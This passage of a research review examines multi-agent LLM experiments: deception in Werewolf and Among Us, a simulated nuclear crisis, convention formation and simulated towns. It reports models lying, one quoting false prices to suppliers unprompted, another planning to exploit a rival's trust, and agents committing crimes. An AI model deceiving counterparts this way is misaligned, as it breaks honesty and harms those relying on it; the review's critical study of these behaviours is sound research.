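Mittal then replaced the Jester with another villager. GPT-4.1's villages won all 11 games, compared with 35% in matching games with a Jester. Random voting would win only about 30% of games of this size without a doctor, so the model could identify suspicious players. Mittal concludes that the villages fail with a Jester because the models do not take its motive into account.

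The fall in village wins is weak evidence for this. If villagers could always identify the three suspicious players but couldn't tell the Jester from the wolves, they might vote the three out in random order. They would then win only when the Jester came last, which is a third of the time and almost exactly the rate in the experiment. Even villagers who understood the Jester's motive perfectly could do no better, because they have to vote somebody out to stop the wolves.

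The wolves' votes are better evidence, since wolves know who the other wolf is. In these games, Jesters and wolves both drew average suspicion scores between 0.65 and 0.81, while villagers and doctors drew between 0.22 and 0.51. A very suspicious player could therefore be either a wolf or the Jester to a villager, but a wolf can infer that any such player other than its partner is probably the Jester. GPT-4.1's wolves had the warning and the facts needed to apply it, but they still voted with the majority.

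Mittal also had DeepSeek-V3.1 guess the hidden roles from the public transcripts. It identified the Jester 25% of the time, which is chance level for four roles. Mittal takes this to mean that the wolves did not recognise the Jester, rather than that they recognised it and misplayed. But DeepSeek-V3.1 read only the public transcripts, and the wolves also had private information.

The votes may have another explanation. A wolf usually benefits from voting with the crowd, because defending a suspect attracts attention. GPT-4.1 may have done this without checking whether it suited a game with a Jester, or it may have misjudged the risk of attracting attention against the risk of letting the Jester win. Asking the wolves during the game who they thought the Jester was, and what that player wanted, would help show whether they misunderstood the Jester's motive or understood it but failed to act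 on it. Mittal suggests such questions for future work.

Changing which player was the Jester from game to game did not remove the effect. In that rerun, with the Jester's lessons switched on, GPT-4.1's wolves voted for the Jester on day one in 93% of games. The problem was less common in the other models, at 20% to 30% of games for DeepSeek and 30% to 40% for Llama. Mittal also counts killing the Jester at night as self-sabotage by the wolves. This is questionable because, although the wolves give up a chance to kill a villager, they also remove a rival who could make them lose.

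DeepSeek won three of ten games as the Jester without the lessons and seven of ten with them, a difference that could easily be luck. Many of its notes were about imitating a wolf without seeming to want attention, and Mittal links the gain to this more elaborate reasoning about others. GPT-4.1 also improved, from 63% to 93% in the larger rerun, although its earlier notes contained little such reasoning.

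All three models are from 2024 or 2025, so these results may not hold for current ones.

### Lies and evasions in Among Us

In the video game Among Us, each player is secretly assigned the role of *crewmate* or *impostor*. Crewmates move between rooms and complete small tasks, while impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates.

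Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crew size and number of impostors. Llama 3.2 played every role, in games of four to eight players. Gemini then sorted 34,882 statements from the meetings by *speech act*, or what a speaker does by saying something. For example, a *directive* is an attempt to get others to act, as in "Let's all check Electrical next", and a *representative* is a claim that something is true, such as an alibi.

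About 98% of the statements were directives. Impostors used representatives slightly more often than crewmates, 1.7% of the time compared with 0.5%.

These figures depend on unreliable labels. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 statements agreed on only 72% of them. When the researchers ran Gemini three times on the full set, it gave the same label each time to only 40.9% of statements. If each run had labelled 98% of statements as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94%, so the runs must have differed far more than the headline figure suggests.

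The labels for deception were more consistent, with 87.2% identical across three runs. Milkowski and Weninger distinguished *falsification* (saying something false), *concealment* (leaving out relevant facts) and *equivocation* (being misleadingly vague). Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or impossible to classify.

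Evasions far outnumbered lies, but the size of the gap is uncertain. A statement such as "I was near Storage, but I didn't really see what happened" could be an impostor's evasion or an honest crewmate's report, and Gemini applied these labels to statements from both roles. Omissions are also hard to identify from a statement alone. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training penalises outright falsehoods but leaves vagueness as a safe alternative. This is plausible, but they did not compare models with different training.

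The preference may also be specific to Llama 3.2. Mittal asked the models to label their own statements. GPT-4.1 reported mostly distorting facts and never fabricating them, while DeepSeek reported that about 62% of its statements as the Jester were fabrications.

None of the three forms of deception predicted which side won. The number of impostors mattered most, and crews that ejected more players won more often, while the amount of talk made almost no difference. Equivocation rose with the number of ejections, which the researchers interpret as a response to social pressure. The rise could also occur because games with more ejections have more meetings, and so more statements of every kind.

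The finding does not show that deception is useless to an impostor. Nearly all the deceptive statements were of one type, which leaves little variation to compare, and impostors can win by killing crewmates without persuading anyone. A better test would let some impostors speak, make others stay silent, and compare the results.

### Deceiving and detecting

A high win rate in these games can come from skill at deceiving or at detecting deception. In Mirakhor's Among Us experiment, ratings based on wins were associated mainly with the ability to detect impostors. Milkowski and Weninger cite earlier work in which reasoning models were better at producing deception than at detecting it.

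Clocktower Radio publishes separate win rates for models on the good and evil sides of Blood on the Clocktower, a more complex game similar to Werewolf. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview won 81% of its games as good and 45% as evil, while DeepSeek V4 Pro won 67% as good and 63% as evil. The two models have almost the same overall rating. Among the 12 highest-rated entries in May 2026, the correlation between the two win rates is 0.02, so a model's win rate on one side barely helps predict its win rate on the other.

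This comparison makes the skills look more independent than they are. A model weak on one side can reach the top 12 only if it is strong on the other, which hides any tendency for good players to be good at both. In the Foaster games, GPT-5 led in both roles, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 were better as villagers than as wolves.

Win rates by side also measure each skill only roughly. The good side can win because the evil side makes a careless mistake, and the evil side can win because the villagers do not coordinate. In a few games, Foaster measured persuasion more directly by asking each villager after every message how willing they were to vote for a particular player. The answers can show which message changed a villager's mind. In one game, a villager's firm commitment to vote for a wolf raised the willingness of two others by 10 and 12 percentage points.

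### What a permitted lie shows

The rules of Werewolf require the wolves to deceive, much as poker allows bluffing, and all the players know that some of them will lie. A model that lies as a wolf is following its instructions, so its lies are weak evidence that it would deceive a user who asked for honest help. The same is true of the Gemma players whose prompt allowed deception in the study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues. The false prices that Opus 5.5 quoted to suppliers in Vending-Bench are more worrying, because nobody had assigned it a deceptive role.

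Kelly argues, in discussing Game Arena, that a lie still shows a model's ability to deceive even when the rules of the game permit it. Researchers can use Game Arena to test how well a model deceives and how well it detects manipulation, without the risks of a real deployment. A model that can defend a false story through two days of questioning might be able to do the same elsewhere if it had a reason to.

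Failure in the game is less informative. Llama's vague impostors may have been unable to invent a good alibi, or their training may have made them reluctant to try. Success also depends on the audience, and the players GPT-5 fooled in the Foaster games were other models. The 60% win rate against human experts in *Multi-agent KTO* is stronger evidence of ability, though it comes from a model trained for this one game. Outside a game, listeners may be less suspicious than Werewolf players, but they may also have more time and better ways to check the facts.

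## Threats and deception in a simulated nuclear crisis

The rules of Werewolf decide who has to lie, but in a crisis between two armed states, each side chooses whether to do what it has announced, and its rival has to guess. Payne (2026) simulated such a crisis with language models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns.

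### Chicken and credible threats

A common model of a crisis is the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

| | Column yields | Column stands firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Row stands firm** | 5, 1 | −15, −15 |

Standing firm is the best reply to a rival who yields but the worst reply to one who stands firm, whereas defection in the prisoner's dilemma is the best reply to either choice. The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In each, one side yields and the other stands firm, and each side prefers the equilibrium in which its rival yields.

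Suppose Row believes that Column will stand firm with probability q. Yielding gives Row 3 − 2q points on average, and standing firm gives 5 − 20q, so Row should yield if q ≥ 1/9. Column's threat can therefore work even if Row thinks it is probably a bluff. If a collision left each side with 0 points instead, Row should yield only if q ≥ 2/3. A worse disaster makes a small risk more frightening, but it also makes the threat harder to believe, because the side that carries out the threat suffers too.

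The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat's credibility depends on showing resolve and limiting one's own options, as a driver in a game of chicken does by throwing away the steering wheel. Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs and argued that the side more willing to climb has an advantage. Robert Jervis studied how leaders misread each other, for example when they mistake defensive measures for preparations to attack.

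A state that consistently does what it says makes its next threat more credible. It can also exploit this reputation by breaking its word when the stakes are highest. The temptation to do so grows near the end of a game, when a good reputation has little future value.

### How a turn works

State Alpha has the stronger nuclear arsenal and State Beta the larger conventional forces. Each turn proceeds as follows:

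1. **Assessment.** Each model judges the situation, its rival's credibility and its own ability to predict events.
2. **Forecast.** It predicts the rival's next action.
3. **Signal and action.** It announces an intended action and privately chooses one, which may differ.
4. **Result.** The program reveals both actions and moves territory towards the side that escalated further. A big enough lead wins the game.

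The models choose from 30 actions, described in words. Payne gives each action a value that the models do not see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out nuclear war. Conventional war has values up to 100, nuclear signalling starts at 125 and the first battlefield nuclear strike is at 450.

Each model sees its rival's signals and actions from the last five turns. If the rival takes a nuclear action far beyond what it signaled, that action stays in memory longer, losing about 15% of its weight each turn.

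A rival sees a signal only on the next turn, together with the action it was about, so the signal cannot mislead anyone about the current move. It can only affect what the rival expects later. The messages in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment had the same flaw.

### What "95%" counts

Payne gives 95% (20 of 21 games) in one passage as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, and in another as the share with "tactical nuclear use". The King's College London headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signalling, while a quotation from Payne on the same page refers to tactical use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports only the figure for tactical use. The table lists the levels separately, and its model columns give the share of each model's games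 in which it reached the level.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 | Games in which at least one side reached it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | 100% | 100% | 93% | 21 |
| Battlefield use (450 or more) | 86% | 79% | 64% | 20 |
| Threat to destroy cities (850 or more) | 64% | 29% | 36% | 16 |
| All-out nuclear war (1000) | 0% | 7% | 14% | 3 |

The second row slightly overstates battlefield use. A threat against cities has a value of 850 or 950, so it counts as "450 or more" even if nobody has fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three such strategic threats, so a few of the 20 games may have had no nuclear strike.

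Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts battlefield nuclear use at about 75% of games, which is close to the average of the three models' rates. Gemini chose all-out war once, although the article reports that no model did.

Nuclear use looks more frequent when counted by game than when counted by action. According to the forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, no model reached 450 in more than 11% of its actions. An average game has about 31 actions. If each had an independent 8% chance of reaching 450, 92% of such games would include at least one action that did.

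### Words and deeds

Payne counts a signal as matched if the action is within 50 points of it.

| Model | Matched its signal | Went further | Did less | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

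Overall, Claude won 67% of its games against other models, GPT-5.2 50% and Gemini 33%.

Payne breaks the match rate down by level only for Claude. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the action was below 200, 27% between 200 and 500, and 40% above 500. In most of the mismatches above 200, Claude's action went further than its signal. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

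The measure exaggerates this pattern. On the conventional part of the ladder, a signal can be five rungs away from the action and still count as a match, because it is within 50 points. On most of the nuclear part, neighbouring rungs are at least 75 points apart, so a signal one rung away counts as a mismatch. Sorting turns by the level of the action also biases the result toward this pattern, because a high action leaves more room for a signal below it than above it.

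Claude's stated reasons are better evidence of deliberate deception. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes a passage in which the model predicts that its rival will count on continued restraint, and plans a dramatic escalation that "exploits that miscalculation".

Payne's main example of deception by GPT-5.2 is weaker. In one game, it signalled 350 on turn 18 but acted at 80. On turn 19, the record shows a signal of 725 and an action of 1000, but GPT-5.2 had chosen 725, as announced, and a random accident raised it to 1000. Gemini, which had predicted a conventional attack, was surprised by the break with GPT-5.2's earlier restraint.

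Gemini often described its unpredictability as a strategy. In doing so, it partly repeated the prompt's description of Beta's leader as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado". Payne says that each model played both states and kept its distinctive style. The role therefore probably doesn't explain all the differences between models, but Gemini's remarks are still weak evidence that it had a strategy of its own.

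### Did threats work?

When one side took an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, its rival lowered its own level on the next turn 25% of the time. For actions at level 450 or above, Payne reports 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in another. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deter, but does not report how often rivals lowered their level after conventional actions, so it is unclear whether nuclear threats made this more or less likely.

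Payne also argues that credibility can speed up escalation, because two copies of Claude believed each other's threats and finished their game in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other equally credible and played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The outcome seems to depend more on what each player is credibly committed to doing than on credibility itself.

### What deadlines changed

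Nine games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline between turns 12 and 20. GPT-5.2's median highest level was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 450 in one of its six games without a deadline (counting its game against itself twice) and in all eight games with a deadline. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline.

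GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0 of 4 to 6 of 8, but this could be luck, since a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The change in its actions is much clearer.

It is less clear that the deadline caused it, because the two groups also used different scenarios. In one deadline scenario, the prompt warns that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". In another, it says that the fall of the regime is at stake and "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the story, and mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when the program did not enforce the deadline. That is the right comparison, but Payne gives no figures for it.

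A known last turn was apparently not enough by itself to make GPT-5.2 use nuclear weapons. In one game, it was losing territory on turn 40 and still aimed to avoid nuclear use. In a deadline game, however, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and chose a battlefield strike. The prompt for that game stressed that whoever held more territory at the deadline would take everything.

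Payne suggests that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. This is possible, though Payne notes that outsiders can't confirm it without access to OpenAI's training details. Running the same scenarios with and without the deadline would at least show whether the deadline matters.

### Why no model gave ground

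The ladder includes eight de-escalating options, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

Payne calls this "somewhat alarming", but the scoring gave the models little reason to concede, and a player that wanted only to win would have had none. The side that escalates further gains territory, one side's gain is the other's loss, and peace earns nothing. In chicken, both players want to avoid a collision. Here, escalation wears down both sides' forces, but mutual destruction occurs only if both choose all-out war on the same turn. The scenario texts also warned that backing down would cost allies, territory or the regime itself.

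The models' refusal to concede is therefore weak evidence that they would reject compromise in a crisis where it could benefit both sides. It does show that they did not put restraint above winning, except perhaps GPT-5.2 in games without a deadline.

### Accidents and missing comparisons

Once a model acts at 125 or above, there is a 5% to 15% chance that the program raises its action by one to three rungs. Only the model whose action was raised learns that this was an accident. These accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended.

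The forum post objects that accidents only raise the level and that Payne includes them in the models' totals. Two of the three all-out strikes were accidents that raised GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 to 1000. Payne reports this, yet also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing to reach 1000". The objection is right about all-out war, which a model chose only once. It matters less for GPT-5.2's change in behavior under deadlines, because 725 and 950 were already extreme choices. Accidents may also have pushed some games past 450, but Payne does not give the battlefield figure excluding accidents.

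No people played under these rules, but Import AI (2026) reports that the models used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans "in the same scenarios". Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide evidence about models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They suspect that models escalate partly because published writing on nuclear strategy discusses threats much more than accepting defeat.

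The results also do not support ranking the three companies. GPT-5.2 was a leading model in February 2026, but Claude Sonnet 4 dated from May 2025, and Gemini 3 Flash was a smaller, faster model than Gemini 3 Pro. All three are now old. Payne sees parallels between the models' styles in this study and in the earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments, but the tournaments used different versions of the models.

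### Other war games

Earlier studies also found escalation. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a war game. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. Max Lamparth and co-authors compared models with human experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive.

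Two studies from August 2026 suggest that models' answers depend heavily on the question they are asked. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real states on single decisions. Every model, including GPT-5.2, recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8% to 22%. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised GPT-5.2's combined rate of nuclear threats and use by only 4 percentage points.

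*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models on a board game in which only the model's side has nuclear weapons and launching them wins immediately. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even when its side was already far ahead. The same model almost never recommended a nuclear strike in the other study, though the two studies differ in several ways. Language also affected some models' launch rates. When an English prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English, its launch rate fell from 93% to 37%.

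Neither study includes a rival that remembers past signals, so neither tests Payne's findings on reputation. The closest to a replication is a small test in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). In its war game, models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The two sides avoided war, even after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear when that side was also given the explicit objective of settling a border dispute on its own terms.

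This fits the suspicion that Payne's rules encouraged escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also cannot tell whether their first two versions differed from Payne's games because of the missing goals or the free-form moves. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single model, varying whether it has an assigned goal and whether it chooses from a menu of moves.

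## Shared conventions and coordination in large groups of agents

In Payne's simulated crisis, one side's gain was the other's loss. In a *coordination game*, by contrast, the players want the same outcome, but they have to choose the same one of several equally good ways to reach it, as drivers do when they pick a side of the road. Sellers who try to hold a high price without talking face a similar problem, because they could settle on many different prices.

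Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave groups of language models a game of this kind. Two agents meet and each names a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. With two letters, Q and M, the payoffs are:

| | Column says Q | Column says M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row says Q** | 100, 100 | −50, −50 |
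| **Row says M** | −50, −50 | 100, 100 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to say Q, and another for both to say M. If the partner says Q with probability p, saying Q earns 150p − 50 on average and saying M earns 100 − 150p, so a player should say Q whenever p is above 1/2. The payoffs favour neither letter. With ten letters, two players who choose at random match once in ten meetings and lose 35 points per meeting on average. Players avoid this loss if they share a *convention*, a choice that everyone makes because everyone else does, although another choice would have worked as well.

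### How a name spreads without a leader

The *naming game* is a simple model of how conventions form. Agents meet in random pairs, and one speaks while the other listens. The speaker says a random word from its own list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the listener knows the word, both delete every other word from their lists. If not, the listener adds it. The table follows four agents through six meetings.

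| Meeting | Word | A's list | B's list | C's list | D's list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A speaks to B | blip (new) | blip | blip | – | – |
| 2. C speaks to D | zorn (new) | blip | blip | zorn | zorn |
| 3. B speaks to C | blip | blip | blip | zorn, blip | zorn |
| 4. C speaks to A | blip | blip | blip | blip | zorn |
| 5. A speaks to D | blip | blip | blip | blip | zorn, blip |
| 6. D speaks to B | blip | blip | blip | blip | blip |

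After two meetings, each word is on two agents' lists. In meeting 4, C happens to say "blip". If it had said "zorn", A would have added that word to its list, and either word could still have won. Once one word is ahead, it gains from more meetings than its rival does, and when every list contains only that word, further meetings cannot change the lists.

Flint Ashery and colleagues replaced these simple agents with language models. Both models in a pair chose a letter at the same time, and each had a record of its last five meetings. The prompt described a game with a single partner rather than a group, so the agents could not have aimed for group-wide agreement.

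Each group contained copies of only one model. Groups of 24 agents, choosing from ten letters, reached a shared convention. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by round 15, and Llama 2 took longer. The number of interactions in a round scales with the size of the group. Measured in these rounds, groups of up to 200 agents agreed at a similar speed.

### A bias that first choices do not reveal

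When agents chose between the letters Q and M, none of the four models picked either letter significantly more often in first meetings. Yet with every model, groups settled on one letter more often than the other.

The figures for Llama 3.1 show how this can happen. Agents that had just matched kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that had just failed switched to their partner's letter 97.3% of the time. If agents always followed this rule, an agent saying Q and one saying M would swap letters when they met, so the number of agents on each letter would stay the same and a divided group could never agree. Agreement therefore depends on exceptions to the rule, and these favoured M. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, the average chance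 of choosing M had risen to 56%, and nearly four-fifths of the excess over 50% came from agents that had failed twice.

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, which fits in that agents acquire such histories only by meeting others. But the percentages measure how one agent responds to a given history. A test of a single agent could therefore find the bias if it supplied a made-up record of past meetings, though tests that start with an empty memory miss it.

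### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always said the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest depended on the model and on whether its groups tended to favour the established letter. It ranged from 2% (one of 48 Llama 3 agents) to 67% (16 of 24 Llama 2 agents, a majority). Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

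The copying rule helps to explain how one committed agent can be enough. An ordinary agent adopts its partner's letter after a failed meeting, but a committed agent never changes, so each failed meeting between the two adds a user of the new letter. Given enough time, one committed agent would convert a whole group that followed the rule perfectly. An agent that remembers several successes with the old letter may not switch after a single failure, which would raise the threshold. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings in this test, while the other models remembered five, so part of the gap between 2% and 67% may come from this difference in memory length.

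Human groups in a similar experiment changed their convention once about 25% of members were committed to a new one. Thresholds for language models vary too widely to give a general figure.

### Who meets whom, and who sees whom

These experiments paired agents at random, but a developer who connects real agents decides which ones talk to each other. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested the effect of pairing agents that already had similar preferences. Ten agents, drawn from four small open models, chose among ten made-up labels for 200 rounds. A program paired agents only if they had given the labels similar probabilities in the previous round.

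This can split a group permanently. Once two clusters drift far enough apart, the program no longer pairs their members with each other, so agents in one cluster never see the other's label. The rule also leaves some agents without a partner for long stretches. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran two controls. The first kept the same active agents in each round but paired them at random. The second kept only the number of pairs and drew the agents from the whole group. The table covers the runs in which agents could remember past meetings.

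| How the program chose pairs | Groups in full agreement in the last round | Pairs of agents giving the same label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar agents only | 21 of 126 | 40% |
| Same active agents, paired at random | 31 of 126 | 51% |
| Same number of pairs, drawn from all agents | 78 of 126 | 85% |

Most of the improvement came from including the agents that the similarity rule had left out. Pairing similar agents was also harmful in itself, and could keep a group divided even when every agent had a partner in every round.

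However, some mixed groups stayed divided even though agents running different models met often. The same models agreed when they played only with copies of themselves. Agreement also did not always last. All 18 groups of 14-billion-parameter Qwen agents with a memory reached full agreement at some point, but only six still had it in the last round. The 7-billion and 32-billion versions kept it every time, so size does not explain the difference.

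Saab and Abdallah had agents answer exam questions instead of choosing labels, so their responses could be right or wrong. The choice of partners changed how right and wrong answers spread, but it did not reliably make the group more accurate.

Seeing what others do can also make a group worse off. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small Qwen model play six games of 20 rounds each, with all ten acting in every round. They varied how many of the others' past actions each agent could see, from none to all. In the games where copying the majority serves the group, more information raised the group's earnings or left them unchanged. Earnings tended to fall with more information in a public goods game, a version of it with a minimum total contribution, and the El Farol bar game. The public goods groups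 did best with no information about individuals, apparently because agents that could see others free-riding did the same.

The arrangement of the links mattered only in the second set of games, where the worst network was two tight clusters joined by a bridge. Free-riding took hold in the clusters, which contradicts a familiar idea from research on human cooperation that clusters protect cooperators from free-riders. The pattern may be specific to this one model, and there were only six games. If three games rise and three fall, the lowest probability that Ilami and Heydari's test can give is 1 in 20, which is the figure they report.

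### What "emergent" should mean

Researchers often call agreement of this kind *emergent*. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) adopts the usual definition, in which the whole group comes to coordinate through local interactions "without the intervention of any centralized institution". By this definition, agreement is emergent if nobody instructed the agents to reach it.

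That condition is necessary but too weak for groups of identical models, which may agree simply because they answer alike. When the agents in the naming game could choose any letter, most picked A before their first interaction. Every group settled on A without being told to, but the agents hardly needed to coordinate to do so.

Saab and Abdallah tested groups of agents that could not remember past meetings. These agents could not adjust to one another, so any agreement beyond chance came from shared preferences. With ten labels, random choices would match 10% of the time, but copies of the same model matched 21% to 26% of the time. None of these 45 groups reached full agreement, whereas groups of every model did when the agents had a memory. Interaction therefore explains most of the agreement, and shared preferences explain a modest part.

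In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) apply the memorisation objection to the naming game. They showed 14 models the prompt and asked what it resembled. Most identified a coordination game, said that it is best to repeat a choice after a success, and often predicted that the players would settle on one option. Barrie and Törnberg also point out that the simulation's code makes agents retain the last name that matched, which would make repeating it trivial.

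Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that the models responded as if they were playing with one partner. If agents had kept the first letter that matched, as the models recommended when asked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would have stayed divided. Flint Ashery and colleagues also defend the rule about matched names as a standard part of the naming game. In the published figures, models occasionally dropped a letter that had just matched, so at least in those cases the code did not determine the choice.

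Knowing the textbook advice could well make a model more willing to copy its partner after a failure, and this copying drives agreement. But no textbook covers whether a group should prefer Q or M, and recall cannot easily explain why some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned a letter that all their members had already agreed on. The bias towards certain letters and the tipping points are therefore better evidence of emergence than the agreement itself.

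### Testing whether a group is more than its parts

A stricter definition requires the group to do something that its members' individual behavior does not explain. Riedl (2025) tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, using a task in which answering alike leads to failure. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guess a number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

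Suppose ten agents must make their guesses add up to 137, and each searches by halving the remaining range. They all guess 25 first, and the sum of 250 is too high. They then guess 12, 18, 15 and 13, which gives 130, and finally 14, which gives 140. Identical agents can't get closer than this because their sum is always a multiple of ten. To reach 137, they need to guess different numbers, such as seven guessing 14 and three guessing 13, but they have no way to assign these roles.

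Riedl measured such coordination with *synergy*, the information that two agents' actions provide only in combination. Imagine that each of two agents guesses high or low at random, and that the next total is too high exactly when their guesses differ. One agent's guess says nothing about the next total, but the two together settle it. That is one bit of synergy. If the agents instead always guess alike and the next total follows them, either guess alone provides the whole bit, which is *redundancy*. In general,

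information from both = unique to the first + unique to the second + redundancy + synergy.

For every pair of agents, Riedl calculated how much synergy their current guesses contained about their next ones. In short games, such measures come out above zero even for unrelated numbers, so Riedl compared each result with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within a round, which keeps the group's total but erases who guessed what. Another rearranges the guesses in time, which breaks the link between one round and the next. Synergy counts as evidence of coordination only if it exceeds the level in the shuffled data.

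Each of the three conditions had 200 groups. In the first, the agents received only the rules and advice to halve the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who loves classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

Synergy between pairs was significant in 37% of the plain groups, 44% of those with personas and 18% of those told to think about others. Judged by this measure alone, the last instruction seems to have reduced coordination, but the agents who received it differed from one another most consistently, and their condition was the only one in which the guesses of three agents jointly predicted the group's later error. Riedl concludes that the instruction turned a collection of individuals into a group with a shared goal and complementary roles.

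The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Under a stricter control, which subtracts the behaviour of agents that simply halve the range, only the third condition still showed synergy. Under a simpler correction of the same data, every condition except the third showed it. A separate test measured whether the group's total predicts its own future better than the individual guesses do. Individually, 3.5% of groups passed, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but the combined results were highly significant.

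The share of groups that found the number did not differ significantly between the three prompt conditions. In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move led it to take turns. The third prompt told the agents to consider what roles others might be playing and to complement them, and the personas gave each agent a different text to respond to, so the roles did not arise without instruction.

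In preliminary games, raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's answers more random, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%. This makes sense because identical agents need something to differentiate them. More reasoning could hurt performance, since copies of the reasoning model Qwen3 sometimes got stuck in endless loops trying to work out what the others would do.

### Five simulated towns

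Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, gave agents far more freedom. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents who had jobs such as engineer, scientist or conflict mediator. Four of the towns each used a single model, and the fifth mixed those models. Agents could move around, talk, keep diaries and pass laws with 70% of the vote. They had to maintain their resources to survive, and they could punch each other, steal, or set fire to buildings.

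The Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents governed their town stably through discussion. All ten Grok 4.1 Fast agents were dead within four days, after 183 crimes by Gizmodo's count. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but they did not do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week. All ten Gemini 3 Flash agents survived, though their town was very violent. According to heise's *Research simulation*, the mixed town had more than 350 crimes and three survivors.

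Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the makers' explanation that the agents had ample time to develop distinct personalities. This explanation fits poorly with the collapse of one town in four days. Akkil and colleagues also observed that models behaved differently in the mixed town than among their own copies, and infer that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours. This inference is plausible and agrees with the results on networks, but each condition had only one town.

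Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the simulation and ran it many times with Grok agents. Runs with identical rules differed widely, so one town is not enough to show how Grok agents typically behave. In one of their studies, a single agent, incited by its prompt, committed 86% to 100% of the crimes. If the first Grok town had a similar agent, we can infer little about the other nine from the town's crime count. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also point out that the original town enforced none of its laws. Agents could report a crime at the police station, but nothing happened. The towns therefore differed in how far agents obeyed rules without enforcement, and the Grok result may not apply where breaking the rules has consequences.

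### The Hugging Face incident

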